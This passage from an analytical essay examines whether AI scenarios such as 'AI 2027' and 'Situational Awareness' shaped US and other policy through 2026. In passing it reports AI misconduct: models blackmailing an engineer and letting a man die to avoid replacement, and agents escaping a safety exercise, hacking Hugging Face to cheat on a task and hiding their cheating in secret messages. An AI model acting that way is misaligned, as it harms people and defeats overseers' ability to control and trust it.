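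Experiments avoid that difficulty but measure only individual judgement. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. Better judgement among students is encouraging, but it does not show that a company or ministry will act differently.

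The European Environment Agency's review *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) found that few people had evaluated government scenarios afterwards. Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro concluded in the same year that officials mostly used scenarios early in policymaking, to raise awareness and frame a problem, and seldom to choose between policies.

### When a story changes a decision

Where a scenario plausibly influenced policy, someone with authority was already inclined to believe it. Reagan loathed nuclear weapons, and Cheney feared a biological attack. Mansholt was as receptive as anyone but achieved almost nothing, because he had no measure that others were prepared to adopt. In the other cases, a measure was available, since smallpox vaccine already existed and a president can sign a computer security directive without asking Congress.

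Scenarios also have more influence when later events confirm them. Dark Winter's influence depended on the anthrax letters, and Shell's directors saw oil prices jump within about a year. Confirmation can come without a disaster, as it did when Vessey asked his own experts about the scenario in *WarGames*.

These conditions also make it difficult to attribute the policy to the scenario. An official who already believes in a danger, has a remedy available and has just seen the danger confirmed would often act anyway. The *WarGames* case is convincing mainly because witnesses remember the question the film prompted, and that question led to the studies. For *The Day After* and Dark Winter, the evidence is mostly that an important person saw the scenario and something happened later.

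Historians also choose their cases from scenarios that became famous, often because a decision followed. Senior officials have probably attended and praised hundreds of other exercises that they later forgot, so the usual effect of a scenario is likely to be smaller than these examples suggest.

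## Whether AI scenarios have changed policy

People who credit a scenario with influencing a government may mean only that a minister read it, or they may mean that a law would not exist without it. The evidence about AI scenarios is easier to judge if one separates four claims, each harder to prove than the last:

1. Officials know the scenario.
2. They adopt its terms, such as its account of what the danger is and when it will arrive.
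3. They change a decision.
4. They would not have changed that decision without the scenario.

*AI 2027* easily meets the first standard. The second is hard to apply because most of the scenario's ideas predate it. None of the best-known cases clearly involves a changed decision, let alone one that would have gone the other way without the scenario.

### The vice president who read it

In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* on a *New York Times* podcast (transcript in Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later, he interviewed Vice President JD Vance on the same podcast (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Vance said he had not listened to the Kokotajlo episode, but told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, and the Irish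 Examiner reports only that he "appeared to reference" *AI 2027* (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*), but it is hard to see what else he could have meant.

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance replied. He was worried about the arms race: if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled.

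In the scenario, members of OpenBrain's committee who oppose a slowdown make much the same argument about DeepCent. Vance could have taken the argument from there, but he could also have heard it from many people in Washington.

Vance's earlier statements are a better guide to whether the scenario changed his mind. When he became Donald Trump's running mate in July 2024, Nover reported that he had called technology companies' focus on existential risk a lobbying tactic. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

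Compared with those statements, "I don't know" is a small step towards taking loss of control seriously. But Douthat had asked him to suppose that AI was already getting out of control, which is a different question from whether to regulate AI that works. His more worried answer may therefore reflect the question rather than a change in his views.

Vance's other remarks as vice president are mostly about the race with China. He told The Blaze that America was probably 12 months, maybe two years, ahead, and might never regain an edge if China caught up. More than a year after the Douthat interview, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how his thinking about AI might become policy. Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*, and his case is good evidence that a scenario can reach the top of a government without changing policy.

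### A hearing full of familiar ideas

On 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with China questioned three witnesses about AI at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". They talked mostly about beating China, but Rep. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that would soon do its own research and write its own programming. Rep. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Rep. Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

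One of the witnesses was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) distinguished a race with China for commercial dominance from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". His red line was AI that could build its own successors, and he suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

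Readers of *AI 2027* would recognise nearly all of this. But in the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), nobody names the scenario or uses any of its inventions, such as OpenBrain, Agent-4 or the superhuman coder. Words like "superintelligence" are weak evidence of the scenario's influence, because people had been using them for years. The idea of a red line at automated AI research is also older than the scenario, since Anthropic put a threshold for it in its safety policy in 2024.

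The members did name other sources. Two asked about Anthropic's experiments, in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer and an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced. Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi brought up a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker before releasing AGI. He also played a clip he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Any member who was worried about 2027 after the testimony would have heard the date directly from an AI company. This makes it very hard to isolate any effect of the scenario, because Clark and Kokotajlo were watching the same technology and giving similar dates.

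Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing as showing a level of "situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable months earlier. That phrase is the title of Aschenbrenner's essay, but it is also an ordinary military term, so the shared wording is weak evidence of the essay's influence.

Most of the legislation raised at the hearing concerned China. The committee's leaders introduced a bill that day to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government, and discussed another to track advanced chips. Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Transformer did not see as a sign of awareness.

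The Senate removed the moratorium the following week by 99 votes to 1. Many senators objected because they wanted states to be able to protect children and artists, a reason that doesn't depend on any opinion about superintelligence.

### When the dates moved

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his estimate was now "around 2030". Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, complained that people who call a forecast "AI 2027" and within months move their estimate to 2030 should change the name. Krishnan is another official who evidently knew about a scenario but was not persuaded by it.

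The complaint about the title was partly fair, because a year in a title is bound to look like a prediction, and few readers will remember that it was only the most likely year. Defenders of the name answered that a vaguer title would have attracted much less attention. They may be right, but the team still had to accept the drawbacks of using a memorable date.

Newspapers then exaggerated the change in the team's forecasts. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in reports by the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others. Some reports implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the team's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

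Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. That is a delay of about two and a half years, counting from mid-2028. Counting from the 2027 in the title instead gives about three and a half. The team accepts some of the blame for the confusion, because it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

Kokotajlo's later date at most gave supporters of limiting state AI regulation another argument. The House had passed a version of the moratorium on state laws in the spring, before he moved his date. The White House limited state regulation through an executive order in December 2025, which Krishnan was instrumental in crafting, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

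The team had moved its forecast dates earlier again by June, when Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported Krishnan's departure. If officials were setting policy by these forecasts, they should have become more cautious as the dates came closer. Officials who cite a forecast only when a revision supports their position are probably not relying on it to set policy.

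### Where the bills of 2026 came from

American politicians proposed much stronger measures in 2026. The order of events helps to show what could have prompted them:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Senator Bernie Sanders drafts a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards |
| April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release |
| 11 May | Sanders calls for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence |
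| July | The public learns that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| July | Employees of AI companies call for tools to pace AI development, and the AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2040* |
| 3 September | Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Late September | Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI |
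| 30 November | Britain's prime minister calls for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI |

Sen. Bernie Sanders already wanted to ban superintelligence before the July incident and the publication of *AI 2040*. He asked for a treaty in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, on the eve of a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. *AI 2040* therefore cannot have prompted the statement or the talks. *AI 2027* could have, but Sanders cited warnings from American and Chinese scientists he had brought to the Capitol.

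Sanders has drawn on similar sources elsewhere. The findings in his office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) start with warnings from experts and industry leaders, and cite open letters from 2023 and 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that at his meeting with the scientists, he quoted Google DeepMind's chief executive and a 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of three leading AI companies had signed.

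The July incident gave Sanders a much more concrete example. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how the agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers for a task and tried to hide their cheating. In his office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders and Casar quote the agents' secret messages and complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier promises to stop development if it became unsafe.

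Neither the announcement nor the one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a scenario. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar said he was concerned because AI companies seemed to admit every few days that their models had escaped control or defied orders.

The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than *AI 2027* does. Sanders and Casar would ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Depending on how a court read "broad", the ban could cover systems far weaker than OpenBrain's. It could also cover the TED-AI that does the alignment research in *AI 2040*, so the bill is closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

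Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. The objection is serious, but it also suggests that the sponsors had little need for a forecast because they could make their case from that summer's news.

A scenario may still have reached Sanders indirectly. Common Dreams reports that he arranged a briefing in September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. People like these follow the scenarios closely and may have found them useful for explaining the danger. But Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, two years before *AI 2027* was published, and Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the open letters that Sanders cites. Sanders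 would very likely have heard similar warnings from them even if nobody had written the scenario.

### A bill that names its source

The evidence of influence is better for the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Its sponsors, Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, want the government's standards agency to track how far AI is automating its own development. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. The sponsors wrote part of the bill around the employees' request within months of the statement.

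Even this shows only that a proposal changed, because Congress has not yet passed the bill. But the link from the statement to the bill is far clearer than any link from *AI 2027* to a bill. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, whom politicians can cite without defending a work of fiction. The employees also asked for something a committee could easily draft, whereas *AI 2027* ends with no policy proposal.

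Some of the signatories had surely read *AI 2027*, and it may have helped convince them, in which case it influenced the bill through them. That is plausible, but people who work on automated AI research every day have other reasons to worry about it. The best evidence would be an account from the organisers of what they had been reading when they wrote the statement.

Khanna's plan is closer to the central worry of *AI 2027*. At the June 2025 hearing, he had asked mainly about jobs and outside checks on high-risk AI. By September 2026, he wanted to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). This was a large change in 15 months. However, the employees' statement had made self-improvement a political issue only two months earlier, and it is a more likely prompt than a scenario from the previous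 spring. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that by then both industry and government figures were calling for a pause.

### London and Beijing

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned in November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would seek an agreement on human control during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Self-improving AI is also a central danger in *AI 2027*. But Burnham spoke after months of incidents, and on the same day that Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals for limiting frontier AI, so he had plenty of other reasons to give the warning. Crediting a scenario would require testimony from a speechwriter or adviser who had used it.

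In the same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced that term in 1965, so its use is not evidence that the essay drew on a recent scenario. The essay also says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, which is a claim about incidents rather than a forecast.

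Chinese officials could also have heard the warning from their own experts. Two of them, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, spoke at Sanders's event in the spring. In Pekingnology's transcript, Zeng agreed that uncontrolled AI development was a substantial threat to humanity and mentioned a statement on superintelligence that both had supported. Xue has chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance. A party journal is much more likely to follow advisers like these than an American website, though the advisers may read such websites themselves.

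### What incidents and campaigns explain

The timing of these proposals suggests that incidents mattered more than scenarios. For more than a year after *AI 2027* came out, Congress's work on AI was mostly about chips, Chinese models and whether states could regulate. The proposed bans on superintelligence and self-improvement came within three months of the Hugging Face attack. Incidents don't fully explain the proposals, because Sanders had already asked for a treaty in May, but they gave him an example voters could understand.

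Company insiders helped make the incidents frightening. An agent that breaks into a website could seem like an ordinary software fault unless somebody explains why it might lead to something worse. After Anthropic employees wrote publicly about the danger, Sanders said that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, according to Common Dreams. Scenarios also describe how such faults could lead to catastrophe, so they may have prepared some people to take the incidents seriously, but politicians seem to prefer quoting the people who build the technology.

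Campaigners were trying to influence public opinion at the same time. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to talk about AI causing human extinction. In Axios's view, Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. If campaigners helped build that audience, some may well have used *AI 2027*, but they had plenty of other material.

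Companies campaigned in the other direction. Transformer reports that in June 2025 a group funded by Meta was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium failed in the Senate, so such spending doesn't always succeed, but it makes the effect of a scenario published on a free website harder to detect.

### Whether the stories speed up the race

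Some critics think scenarios have changed policy for the worse. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports a worry that dramatic timelines could encourage reckless acceleration in the name of winning. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* gives more power to the companies racing hardest towards AGI.

The blogger SE Gyges makes the political version of this charge. Gyges thinks readers mostly take *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China, whatever its intended message. Chinese spies and DeepCent drive much of the plot, and only the American AI is ever aligned, so making AI safe and making sure America wins look like the same goal. Vance read the story and worried that a pause would let China win. Gyges concludes that if *AI 2027* was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely.

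A reader replied that Washington had been thinking in terms of competition with China for over a decade, so the scenario could hardly have introduced the idea. Given that background, having a vice president discuss a pause without dismissing it was a considerable achievement. Gyges answered that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, they will always choose beating China.

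The reply is right about where Vance's view came from, since he was already arguing against restraint in Paris before he could have read the published scenario. But Gyges has a good point about how people read. A reader who remembers the Chinese theft better than the American AI that kills almost everyone has missed the most important part. A writer who wants politicians to consider a pause should expect them to ask about China first, and *AI 2027* gives them little reason to think a pause could be mutual. In the ending where people survive, America never gets a treaty to slow down. *AI 2040* deals with this question at length, which may be the best answer the team could have given.

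Officials also think of the race when a warning has no Chinese villain. After Chinese scientists called for cooperation at Sanders's event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He reached the same conclusion as Vance from almost the opposite kind of story. This suggests that officials already think in terms of a race, and that removing DeepCent from the plot would have made little difference to them.

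### Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project

The charge is stronger against Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, because he recommended that America win the race to AGI. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its first recommendation to Congress that it fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar national project.

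The proposal closely resembles the essay and came soon after it. The essay had also reached people near the centre of American politics, as Ivanka Trump recommended it online that September. But Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the proposal, had published a book about a technological war with China in 2021, and he was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the American military. He may have found the essay useful, but he hardly needed to read it to conclude that America should compete with China. The Manhattan Project is also an obvious comparison for anyone proposing a large and urgent government programme.

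Members of Congress were still making the comparison at the June 2025 hearing. Rep. Ritchie Torres wanted America to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Rep. Zach Nunn called AI the Manhattan Project of this generation. Neither mentioned Aschenbrenner or the commission. Clark replied that the analogy was imperfect, because private companies had built frontier AI and the government would not be starting from the same place.

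This is probably the best example of officials adopting a scenario's terms, and those terms favour racing. But the commission only made a recommendation, and private companies still run the leading AI projects. Aschenbrenner seems to have strengthened an argument that powerful people were already making, so the essay's own effect is hard to measure, as is the effect of *The Day After* on Reagan.

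The difference between the two texts may also indicate which kind of message spreads. Aschenbrenner told officials to do more of what many already wanted to do, whereas Kokotajlo's team asked them to consider giving up an advantage. If stories mainly reinforce what their readers already believe, a warning about a race will tend to encourage people who want to win it, even when its author would prefer them to stop racing.

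### What the authors wanted, and what readers take away

The AI Futures Project denies trying to make its forecast come true. The team says it hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading and how to steer it toward a better outcome. In its January 2026 post, the team also asks people to prepare for AGI and superintelligence because they might come soon.

The scenario did very well on the first of these aims: millions of people read it, and the vice president discussed it in public. But the aims are modest, and the team would presumably have been disappointed if a broad conversation took place and everyone kept racing anyway. The team set itself a harder test with *AI 2040*, which recommends particular measures. If a government adopts inspections of AI research along the lines of Plan A, its officials may well say where they got the idea, which would be better evidence of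 influence than a vice president's remark on a podcast.

Experiments can test more directly whether stories about AI catastrophe change people's views. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

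These results count against the common objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, and they suggest that a few words can move opinion at least a little. But a headline is very different from a scenario that takes an hour or more to read, and survey answers may not lead to votes or letters to senators. People who choose to read all of *AI 2027* are also probably more interested in AI than the average participant.

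The same method could settle part of the argument between Gyges and the scenario's defenders. Researchers could give some readers *AI 2027* as published and others a version in which OpenBrain's closest rival is another American company. They could then ask both groups whether the United States should pause. If readers of the original were noticeably more inclined to race, Gyges would be right about the effect of the Chinese plot, at least on ordinary readers. The result might not apply to a vice president, but congressional staff, who write most bills, would be reasonable participants.
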